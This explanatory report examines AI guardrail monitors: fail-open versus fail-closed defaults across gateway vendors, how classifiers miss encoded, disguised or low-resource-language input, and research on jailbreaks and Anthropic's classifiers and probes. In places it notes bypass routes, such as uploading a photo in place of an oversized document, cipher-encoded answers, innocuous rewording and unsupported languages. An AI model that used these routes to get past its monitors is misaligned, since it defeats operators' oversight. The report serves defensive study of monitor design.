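LiteLLM uses the same Google service, Model Armor, but blocks attachments that the service cannot scan. These are documents above 4 MB, files that fail to decode and attachments whose scan returns an error. The reply gives the reason so the sender knows what to fix. For an oversized file, it includes the file's size and the limit.

LiteLLM also blocks attachments that an application supplies as a link or a file ID, because the gateway never receives the contents. This blocks a lot of innocent use, since, as LiteLLM notes, Google's model platform, Vertex AI, recommends supplying attachments this way. The gateway therefore has a setting that lets these references through unscanned while still blocking oversized documents and genuine errors.

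The strict default covers only attachments that LiteLLM recognises as documents. Images pass through unscanned because the part of Model Armor that LiteLLM uses for attachments does not support them. A tenant who gets an error when uploading a 5 MB PDF of a letter can therefore get an answer by uploading a photo of it instead, even though the guarded model may be able to read both.

TrueFoundry, a rival gateway, made the opposite choice with the same scanner, Google's Model Armor. It lists the integration's default strategy as "enforce_but_ignore_on_error", which blocks violations but ignores errors. Google's service doesn't require the companies that build on it to use either default.

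Databricks blocks requests in more situations than LiteLLM does. Its guardrails use a language model as the judge, and the gateway blocks a request if the judge fails, takes too long or returns an answer the gateway cannot parse. The error codes distinguish these failures from violations (a timeout produces DEADLINE_EXCEEDED and a violation produces BAD_REQUEST), so the developer can tell whether to retry the request.

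A newer Databricks system extends this rule. According to Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables*, as it stood in November 2026, a check results in a denial if it meets any error, including missing information or an unrecognised verdict from an outside vendor's filter. Yet the system skips some content it cannot read. One check looks for planted instructions in the results that agents receive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. If a file embedded in a result is too large or cannot be decoded, Databricks omits it and has the judge assess the rest.

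The judge then finishes without an error, so the rule about errors never applies. Databricks blocks content when its check breaks but lets through the part of a tool result that its check cannot read. LiteLLM, by contrast, blocks the request when it cannot decode an attached document.

### Why a vendor might fail open

The vendors that block unchecked content have explained why. Databricks wants to prevent a temporary fault in the judge from becoming a way to bypass the customer's policies. LiteLLM expects most customers would rather block a large document than forward it unscanned. Microsoft and OpenAI describe their defaults without explaining them.

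Speed is probably one of Microsoft's reasons for letting unchecked answers through. Azure does this when the filter cannot finish "in time", which suggests that the company does not want a slow filter to delay every reply. Databricks' stricter gateway gives each check two attempts of 15 seconds, so a user could wait half a minute and then receive an error.

Another likely motive is uptime. Suppose a model and its filter each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The model alone is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, but a product that stops whenever its filter fails is down for about 86. OpenAI presents its library as a drop-in replacement for the usual software that connects to its models, and developers would be annoyed if adding it broke a working application.

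But that annoyance has some value, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, because a developer whose application stops over a misspelt model name will probably correct it that day. Vendors can reduce the downtime without skipping the check. Databricks, for example, lets customers name a backup judge that takes over when the usual one is overloaded or has a server fault.

Some vendors leave the decision to the customer. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its guardrails software describe a connection to a filter from the security company F5, with a setting to fail open or fail closed when F5's service returns an error. Microsoft may have a similar view, since it tells developers that their response to filtered content will depend on the application. But customer choice justifies offering a setting, not any particular default. The default mainly affects developers who haven't thought about the matter, since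 those who have can change a permissive default as easily as a strict one.

During an outage, it is reasonable to let requests through to preserve speed and uptime, at least in a product where a missed violation does little harm. Speed and uptime are poor reasons to let through a document that is too long for the filter, because the filter is working and reports the problem promptly, and a retry will not help. The sender also controls the document's length, but rarely controls whether the vendor's server fails.

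An operator might therefore want to fail open during outages but refuse or split oversized documents. Model Armor's messages make this possible for text, because they give the token limit as the reason for the skip. LiteLLM's main setting does not separate the two cases. An operator who turns it off to keep the product running through a Google outage also lets every document above 4 MB through unscanned, even when Google's service is working.

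## How well do AI classifiers cope with encoded and disguised text?

The strongest AI classifiers catch most encoded text because they are language models that can decode the common encodings themselves. Small or old classifiers often miss it. Requests disguised as ordinary prose are harder to catch, since a classifier can read every word and still find nothing wrong.

An encoding rewrites text by a public rule, as Braille turns letters into patterns of dots, and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. Reversing encryption also requires a secret key. Most encoding is innocent, but it is also used in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

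### The explanation from 2023

Encoding a harmful request often got early chatbots to answer it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attributed this to a mismatch between two stages of training. A model first learns skills such as decoding from a large and varied body of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much narrower set of examples that probably includes little encoded text. The model can therefore understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

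The researchers sent 32 harmful prompts to GPT-4 in plain English, and it answered one. When they encoded the prompts and asked for encoded replies, it answered 11. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one of the encoded prompts. Its replies to 29 of the 32 were unclear, apparently because it couldn't follow the encoding. Better safety training doesn't explain its lower count, since several role-play jailbreaks worked on it far more often than on GPT-4.

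Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode. Meeting this standard would be expensive and would rule out many small, cheap monitors.

They had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence for the explanation is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the causes are not understood well enough.

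Jailbreaking has become harder since then. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) summarised what the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found by attacking companies' safeguards to test them. Over six months, the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but the testers still broke every system they tried. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and Davies credited the gains to engineering effort. This fits the 2023 argument that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself.

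### Which texts a classifier can decode

A classifier may miss an encoded request because it cannot read the text, or because it reads the text and fails to act. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) separates these two failures. The researchers asked the language models underlying two older open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, to write out encoded texts in plain form. Wherever the test gave a valid measurement, neither model recovered any of the texts. Showing such a classifier more examples of harmful requests in plain English would probably not help, since it cannot tell that an encoded text contains one.

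Decoding the text first can help a great deal. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small, fast classifier that caught only 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts as sent, but all 100 once the software had decoded them. Before decoding, their average score was 0.09, well below the blocking threshold of 0.25. This kind of normalisation works only for encodings that the software recognises.

Larger models can often do without this step. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested commercial models on program code containing indicators of compromise (traces that reveal an attack). Every model found the indicators in plain code, and most still did well after the researchers encoded them or rearranged the code around them. After encryption, the models found essentially none.

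A rule that refuses all encoded text would therefore refuse a lot of material that a modern classifier could read and judge on its content. The dangerous texts are those that the guarded model can read and the monitor can't. Encrypted text is not among them if the guarded model is a chatbot without the key, because the chatbot can't read a question hidden there and so can't answer it. An agent that has the key and a decryption tool could read it.

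Low success rates against small models can therefore be misleading. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested three simple disguises on five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The disguises succeeded 1.3% of the time on average. The two that scrambled the text completely averaged 0.2%, while the one that left much of it recognisable averaged 3.5%. The models may have refused the scrambled requests, or they may have failed to decode them, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. If they failed to decode them, the protection would disappear when an operator switched to a more capable model.

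### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic has published two detailed studies of classifiers built to withstand disguise. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to block universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most harmful questions in a field. Their main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone with little training could use a jailbreak that works repeatedly to get through a long process, whereas one that works once may give them only a fragment of information.

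The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For example, explaining school chemistry is allowed, but helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not. A language model used the list to write many harmful and harmless conversations, and the researchers created variants by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak styles. They then trained two classifiers on the results, one to read the prompt and one to read the answer as the guarded model wrote it. The second classifier updated its score with each token and could stop the answer partway through.

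The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitting 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One had appeared to, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

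The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues built an improved version with more examples of harmless topics, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. This version led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant.

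The fall from 44% to 0.38 points exaggerates the improvement, because the later version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved methods to the prototype's broader list of topics, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, still far below 44%. However, the participants had attacked only the strict prototype. The evidence for the improved version came mainly from automated tests, in which Claude alone blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts and the guarded system blocked more than 95%.

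The automated tests included ciphers and translations, and some used kinds of disguise that were absent from the classifiers' training data. Larger classifiers lost less accuracy on these unfamiliar disguises, and training on a wider variety of disguises generally made classifiers more robust. Both findings support the case for safety-capability parity, though the classifiers in the improved version were based on a smaller model than the one they protected.

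In February 2025, Anthropic tested the technique publicly by inviting anyone to try to make a guarded chatbot answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had got it to answer all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Ciphers and encodings aimed at the answer classifier were among the most successful strategies, so the classifiers missed some encoded text even though they had been trained on it.

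### What the written rules say about unreadable text

The published constitution for chemical weapons covers only topics and does not mention codes. But the prompt classifier also received standing instructions with each conversation, which required it to flag as harmful any conversation so obscure that the classifier has "no idea what it's talking about". It also had to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message contains.

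This is a written policy of failing closed on unreadable text, in a system built by Anthropic. The policy is to flag unintelligible conversations "so we can investigate further", which sounds like escalation to a person. However, the classifier could only answer harmful or not harmful, and the system blocked whatever the classifier labelled harmful. The system would therefore refuse a garbled but innocent message, and Anthropic would count it together with requests about weapons.

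Sharma and colleagues give success and refusal rates for whole classifiers, not for individual instructions, so it is hard to judge how much protection the rule provided. Like any rule for unreadable text, the rule also misses coded messages that seem to make sense.

### Judging an answer together with its prompt

The second study, by Cunningham and colleagues, began with attacks that got past the earlier design. Some split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and had the guarded model put them back together. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could understand it without the prompt.

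The prompt can reveal what a disguised answer means. Suppose two colleagues planning a surprise party agree to call the cake "the quarterly report", and one later tells the other that the quarterly report is in the fridge. Someone who heard the agreement will know where the cake is, but someone who overhears only the later remark will find it odd at most. The separate answer classifier was like the second listener because it received the answer without the prompt.

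The exchange classifier, which also sees the prompt, is in the same position as the second. It also helps with requests split into pieces, because the guarded model often reassembles them as it starts to answer and tends to produce text that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block.

Testers found serious failures about half as often in the exchange classifier as in the older design. A failure counted as serious if one attack got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. If the two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about one time in four. The new system also used a larger model to judge answers, so some of the improvement may have come from that model and not from the added context.

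The study then tested two systems that use less compute and also judge the prompt and answer together. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for all four.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Share of real traffic refused or flagged | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
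| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The three newer systems together had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries. This result is harder to attribute to chance, though the researchers also changed the underlying models and some test questions.

### Reading everything cheaply and some things carefully

A cascade screens everything quickly and re-examines only what looks suspicious, like the two-pass check in Claude Code's auto mode. The two-stage system kept costs down by having a small classifier screen the traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one.

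The final system replaces the small classifier with an activation probe. The probe multiplies each number it reads inside the guarded model by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of numbers at one token, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd word would not trigger an alarm. In use, a running average serves the same purpose.

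A probe takes very little computing because it reads numbers the guarded model has already produced. In an example using open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Probes may be especially useful for disguised text. If the guarded model has decoded a message, the model's internal numbers may reflect its meaning, even if a separate classifier cannot decode the text. A probe could provide some of the parity that the 2023 paper called for without the need for a second large model. The study pooled its results across many kinds of jailbreak, so they do not show how much a probe helps with encodings in particular. But the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

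When the probe's score is high enough, the system runs the separate classifier and combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the classifier, and the system would finally flag about 500. Cunningham and colleagues measured this 0.05% flag rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious failure but no universal jailbreak.

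Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures come from different traffic and different versions of the classifiers. When the researchers rebuilt the older design for the second study, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also flags slightly more traffic than either of the two exchange systems before it. Its main advantages are its lower compute use and its record in testing.

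### Limits of the tests

The researchers report that expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers also warn that faults in the surrounding software can let attacks through however good the classifier is, as the 128-token error did. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. It recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

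Results also depend on how researchers count failures. These studies do not count an attack that gets answers to two of eight questions as a serious failure, though a single answer could still do harm. Anthropic and its critics argued over this kind of distinction in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker's claim, which Anthropic rejected, to have jailbroken the company's new model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic described another jailbreak, which had prompted US government action, as narrow and not universal. The company has since drafted a jailbreak severity scale, which may make such arguments easier to settle.

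### Disguise that looks like ordinary prose

Many disguised requests contain no strange characters. Sharma and colleagues found two common strategies among the best attacks on the 2025 prototype, neither of which relied on unreadable text. Participants either reworded a harmful question so that it sounded innocent, or got the model to write at such length that some of the answer matched the grading criteria. Participants also tried encodings, but these were not among the main strategies that worked.

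Small classifiers show the same weakness. *Reflex-Guard* caught every encoded prompt after decoding, but at its usual threshold it caught none of 60 prompts that hid their meaning in their structure. These prompts scored 0.05 on average, lower than encoded text that the software had not decoded.

Refusing unreadable input would not have stopped these prompts, because the classifier could read them. Some failures come from missing context, which an exchange classifier can partly supply, and others from misjudging the purpose of a readable request. A strict rule on encodings might push attackers towards such disguises. The rule would still be worthwhile if these disguises were harder to devise or produced worse answers, but the studies do not show whether either is true.

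### What disguise costs the attacker

Disguising text can make the guarded model less accurate, because the model has to decode the question, solve the problem and disguise its answer at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two attacks to GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly in plain English, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

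*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) offers a way to express such losses. The "tax" is the share of a model's usefulness that a jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

The model therefore lost 34% of its accuracy under the milder attack and 56% under the harsher one. The effective loss is larger, because each question has four options and guessing would score about 25%. The milder attack left about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the harsher one left about 15%.

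These errors matter most in long tasks. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a 50-step process in which every step must succeed. They assumed a 95% chance of success at each step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. An attacker who got full detail for 60% of the steps and half detail for the rest would be about 100,000 times less likely to finish than someone with an unguarded model. Real attackers can repeat a failed step or ask follow-up questions, so this figure is not an estimate of actual risk.

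Poor answers may also be easier to catch. In the 2025 study, the answer classifier did better on unfamiliar kinds of attack than on familiar ones. The researchers suggested that the unfamiliar attacks had weakened the guarded model and made its answers look more suspicious.

But an operator can't rely on this protection, because some disguises weaken the model much less than others. Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. The test figures also come from a 2025 model, and a stronger one may be better at decoding and reasoning at once. Some attackers need only a short answer, and even a weakened model may be good enough for that.

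### Treating encoding as a sign of attack

Some companies treat the use of a code as suspicious in itself. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, an optional filter for jailbreaks and planted instructions, classifies a request for encoded output as an attack. One of Microsoft's examples is a single sentence asking to hold the conversation in an encoding, with no harmful request attached. Anthropic's instruction to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher follows the same logic.

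Such rules have an advantage over refusing unreadable text. The request to start using a code is usually in plain language, so the monitor can act before the conversation becomes unreadable and doesn't have to detect its own failure to understand. The rules can't help if the user starts writing in code without asking first. They may also catch innocent people, such as a child inventing a secret alphabet or a programmer who needs text in a particular format. As worded, Anthropic's instructions could even catch someone explaining the grammar of a little-known language.

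How strongly a code suggests an attack depends on how many innocent people use codes. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are attacks, and that half of the attacks and one in a thousand innocent conversations use a code. About 1,050 conversations would then be coded, and 50 of them would be attacks. A coded conversation would be almost 500 times as likely to be an attack as an average one, but about 95% of coded conversations would still be innocent.

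Given these numbers, encoded text is a good reason to look more closely but weak grounds for accusing anyone. Microsoft's customers can act on this difference to some extent. They can set the filter to block the request or only to attach a note to it, in which case their application determines what happens next.

Microsoft also uses encoding as a defence. An optional feature called Spotlighting encodes outside documents before the guarded model reads them. The encoding marks the documents as less trustworthy than the user's words, which makes the model less likely to obey instructions planted in them. This works only if the model can read encoded text. A monitor placed after this step would receive documents that the operator had encoded, so a blanket rule against encoded input would block the operator's own safeguard.

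## What happens when the input is in a language the monitor barely knows?

The monitor usually returns a verdict even if it has seen very little of the language. In tests, classifiers miss harmful requests in some languages and block harmless ones in others.

### The languages that vendors list

AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the Guardrails filters, which Amazon's cloud customers can put around a model, "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". It strongly recommends that customers test the languages they intend to use.

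AWS's language support varies by filter. In the Standard tier, the harmful-content filter covers about 80 languages, but AWS tuned it for 17 of them and only tested it in the rest. In the Classic tier, it covers only English, French and Spanish. The filter for topics a customer has banned covers Hausa, Amharic, Somali, Igbo and Zulu, which the harmful-content filter does not. Neither filter covers Yoruba. Both cover Swahili, but the sensitive-information filter does not, so a company with Swahili-speaking customers could catch threats but miss bank details.

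Microsoft trained and tested Azure's text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Its documentation, as of November 2025, says the service can work in many others but the quality might vary, and tells customers to test it themselves. Meta's open classifier, Llama Guard, also supports eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers in Polish. Meta's list has Hindi and Thai instead of Japanese and Chinese.

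For messages in other languages, these filters can fail open without any signal. Faroese, the language of the shop customer in the earlier example, isn't on any of the AWS lists. If a Faroese message contains a threat, the filter may recognise nothing in it and return the same result as for a harmless English message. A fail-closed setting doesn't help, because no check has failed. The only warning is in the documentation, which the developer may have read months earlier or not at all.

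If the monitor doesn't flag unsupported languages, a developer can do so by running a language detector first and checking the result against the vendor's list. Google's Model Armor used to make a similar comparison. But detectors make mistakes too, especially on short messages and sentences that mix languages.

### Whether the guarded model refuses by itself

A harmful message that gets past the monitor does less damage if the guarded model refuses to answer it. Early evidence suggested that models might not refuse when the message was in a low-resource language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful English prompts into such languages raised the rate at which they got past one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

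Results for newer models are more mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 315 prompts in each of ten languages to models from five companies. They tested 61 configurations, mostly the same models at different randomness settings, and collected ten answers to every prompt from each configuration, or 1.9 million in all. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the answers. On a sample of 300, its judgments of whether an answer was safe matched those of each of two human graders more than 93% of the time.

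Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers more often in English than in low-resource languages. Those 22 were the 16 Grok configurations, the four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. On average, the Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older research would predict.

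Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it had failed to understand the questions. They found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of its responses. After they corrected for this, the English rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points above the rate in every low-resource language.

Many of the 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, so they are not independent cases. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but the group now included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok. The reversal therefore appears in both tests, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

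An average for a whole language can also hide weak spots. To find them, the researchers used a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a pupil and each prompt as an exam question:

probability of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general ability to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole is γ, and any further difficulty of this prompt in this language is τ. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ, as before, turns the result into a probability.

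Even after allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. These figures exclude 40 prompts used to fix the scale. The largest gaps were more often in physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offences, than in abstract harms such as discrimination. A model can therefore have a good overall score in Swahili and still respond badly on particular subjects.

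This study measured how often models refuse, not how well separate monitors work, and a smaller monitor may know fewer languages. The results suggest that when an ineffective filter lets a harmful Bengali message through, the model itself will often refuse it. But the study covered only closed commercial models, so an operator who runs a small open model can't assume the same.

### How separate classifiers do

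Tests of separate classifiers show that a single error rate can mislead. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) machine-translated about 29,600 English prompts into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao, Burmese and Chinese, and set aside about 266,000 of the resulting prompts for testing. The larger of two Llama Guard versions caught 58.8% of ordinary unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% in the other languages. OpenAI's moderation service caught 59.7% in English and 29.4% in the other languages.

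The smaller Llama Guard caught about 45% of the unsafe prompts in both cases, but this doesn't show that it can handle a change of language, because it did no better than chance. Only 36% of the prompts it flagged across the whole test were unsafe. Given the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, it must have flagged about 46% of the safe ones too.

Shan and colleagues then trained their own classifier, starting from a language model built for the region. Training raised the share of unsafe prompts it caught from 15% to 97.2%, so being able to read a language is not enough to make a good monitor. Of the prompts the trained classifier flagged, 98.9% were unsafe, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.6%. These figures probably overstate its accuracy. The training and test prompts came from the same collections and went through the same translation service, and the safe prompts came from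 a different collection than the unsafe ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the collections' styles. The main scores are also averages across languages, which can hide poor performance in one of them.

Nobody has enough examples to train a separate classifier for every language. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover 100 languages by training a classifier on 13. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing language model represented them, and trained on one or two from each group. They scored the classifier with F1, a number from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that were harmful.

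The approach worked fairly well on 11 low-resource languages that were not in the training data. The larger version averaged an F1 score of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 in the 11 languages. The smaller version averaged 83.7 in English but only 77.7 in Thai and 78.5 in Icelandic. These non-English tests all used machine translations. On a collection that people had written about their own cultures, the larger version scored only 56.8. F1 doesn't show how many harmless prompts a classifier blocks, so an operator can't use these results to work out how many Icelandic speakers would be wrongly refused.

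*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives both error rates. It describes two open classifiers that the company Astroware trained on English and 46 other languages. One is about five times the size of the other.

| Languages | Harmless prompts blocked, smaller model | Harmless prompts blocked, larger model | Harmful prompts missed, smaller model | Harmful prompts missed, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
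| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |

In the two weakest groups, the classifiers blocked more than half of the harmless prompts and also missed more of the harmful ones than in any other group. The smaller model caught 94% of harmful prompts in Indic languages, but it did so by flagging most prompts, so an operator who saw only the misses might think it worked reasonably well there.

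The last two rows probably describe one language each. Astroware also used a public test set of 17 languages, in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. Weighting the groups by the number of languages each has in that set reproduces the overall false positive rates that *HaloGuard 1.0* reports, 23.9% and 19.2%. If the table is based on that set, the worst result is for Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and is on both Amazon's and Meta's lists. The table has no row for the seven African languages in the training data.

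### When a script becomes a sign of danger

Part of this over-blocking comes from how developers build training data. To teach a classifier to recognize harmful requests in Chinese, a developer might translate a few thousand harmful English prompts but no harmless ones. Almost every Chinese text in the training data is then labelled unsafe, so the classifier can label nearly all of them correctly during training just by detecting the script.

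An early version of HaloGuard learned this shortcut. It was almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe.

Astroware's remedy was to include both harmful and harmless training examples in every language. For each of the narrow topics in its rules, it wrote harmful English prompts and matched them with harmless ones that used similar words. A request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators examine a burnt building. It then translated each pair into every language. Because the script and much of the vocabulary appear under both labels, neither reliably indicates harm, and the classifier has to classify prompts by what the person is asking for. The company also applied encodings to both harmless and harmful prompts.

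This helped only partly. *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that the classifiers still flag too much text based on its script alone. It attributes the poor Indic and Southeast Asian results mainly to a shortage of harmful examples, which made up 28.7% and 30.1% of the training data in those groups, compared with 45.4% in English. That explanation is doubtful, because the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, yet the classifiers did far better in those languages.

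The same people can also have their harmless messages flagged and be left unprotected from hateful ones. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on pairs of hateful and harmless messages. In some pairs, both messages used the same slur, one as an attack and the other in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling hateful messages from harmless ones. One system made both kinds of error most often in the same language.

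They also found that if researchers report only false positives, a system can appear fairest to the language it reads worst. A classifier that recognises nothing in a language never flags text in that language, so it never wrongly blocks anyone. Changing the threshold won't fix this, because the classifier still won't be able to distinguish a threat from a joke in Amharic.

### One language in several forms

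Lists of supported languages are also too coarse, because people write the same language in different ways. For example, many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters. AWS lists Hindi in Latin letters as supported by its banned-topics filter but not by its harmful-content filter. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, more capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

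Facebook faced an extreme version of this problem in Myanmar. For years, most people there used Zawgyi, a font that assigned the computer codes for Burmese letters differently from Unicode, the international standard. A post that looked normal on a phone with Zawgyi was scrambled when read by software built for Unicode, including hate speech detectors. Refusing posts that its systems couldn't read would have kept much of the country from posting. Facebook later introduced tools to detect Zawgyi and convert it, a form of the normalisation that network engineers had used on internet traffic.

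Letting the posts through was dangerous too. According to an independent assessment commissioned by Facebook and cited by Sabadin and colleagues, the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. The font was at most one cause of that failure.

Spoken dialects cause similar trouble. Meta, which owns Facebook, hired the consultancy BSR to review its conduct during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR (2022) found that Meta had wrongly removed some content and left up some that broke its rules, in both Arabic and Hebrew. Relative to the number of users, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content. The evidence also indicated that it left up more rule-breaking Hebrew content.

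Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR thought Hebrew violations stayed up largely because of this gap and the loss of Hebrew-speaking staff shortly before the crisis. It also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect than for others, because the dialect is less common and the classifiers were trained on the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may not have understood it. Wrongful removals also left "strikes" on people's accounts. These strikes made their later posts harder to find and stayed unless the person appealed.

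These findings call for some caution because BSR had no data on how often people broke the rules in each language, and it judged Meta's internal figures too weak to publish in detail. Language was also only one cause of the difference. Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which partly reflect US law, affected Palestinians more because Hamas governed Gaza.

Refusing unsupported languages would have done little good in either case. The rule would have blocked everyone who wrote in Hebrew, including people reporting attacks, and it would not have applied to Palestinian posts because Arabic was supported. Meta (2025) chose a narrower remedy for Arabic. In November 2024 it launched a system that sends posts to the reviewers most likely to understand their dialect. The company expects fewer errors but has published no figures on whether they have fallen.

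### Refusing unsupported languages

If a monitor refused every message in an unsupported language, someone writing in Faroese only to avoid detection would have to switch to a language the monitor can interpret. This would improve security most when the guarded model understands the unsupported language well but seldom refuses harmful requests in it. The gain is smaller when the model refuses them about as reliably as it does in English, as some models did in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

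Refusing these inputs harms people who did nothing wrong. Yoruba, for example, has tens of millions of speakers. Those who also know English can switch, with some loss of ease and precision, but those who speak only Yoruba lose the service altogether. They may also have the fewest alternatives, because less information is available online in Yoruba. An attacker, however, can usually get a text translated in seconds.

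The case for refusing whole languages is therefore weak for a general-purpose assistant used worldwide, but it can be stronger for a narrow service. The booking assistant of a swimming pool in Helsinki might accept only Finnish, Swedish and English, because nearly all its customers can use one of them and the others can telephone. It should say which languages it accepts and how to reach a person, and it shouldn't record a message in another language as an attempted attack. But an assistant that can only book swimming lanes can do little harm in any language, so its owner may not need the rule.

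The fact that a system serves few people doesn't alone justify refusing these inputs. A clinic's assistant may serve only one town, but a patient who can't describe chest pain in the local language may need help more urgently than anyone else who writes that day.

### Translating before checking

Instead of refusing a message, operators can translate it into English and have the monitor check the translation. The monitor then works in its strongest language, and operators don't have to train a new monitor.

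Results for Indian languages are encouraging. Bansal and Mishra tested their larger multilingual classifier on prompts that reflect Indian norms. It scored 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on English translations, while an English-only classifier of similar size scored 88.1 on the translations. In this test, translating the prompts and using the English-only classifier worked better than having the multilingual one read the originals.

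Translation can also remove the content a monitor is meant to detect. When native speakers reviewed 945 translated prompts for Zhang and colleagues, they found notable problems or worse in about 11%. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a monitor would receive a harmless question instead of one about car theft. These errors arose in translation from English, but translation into English can go wrong in the same way.

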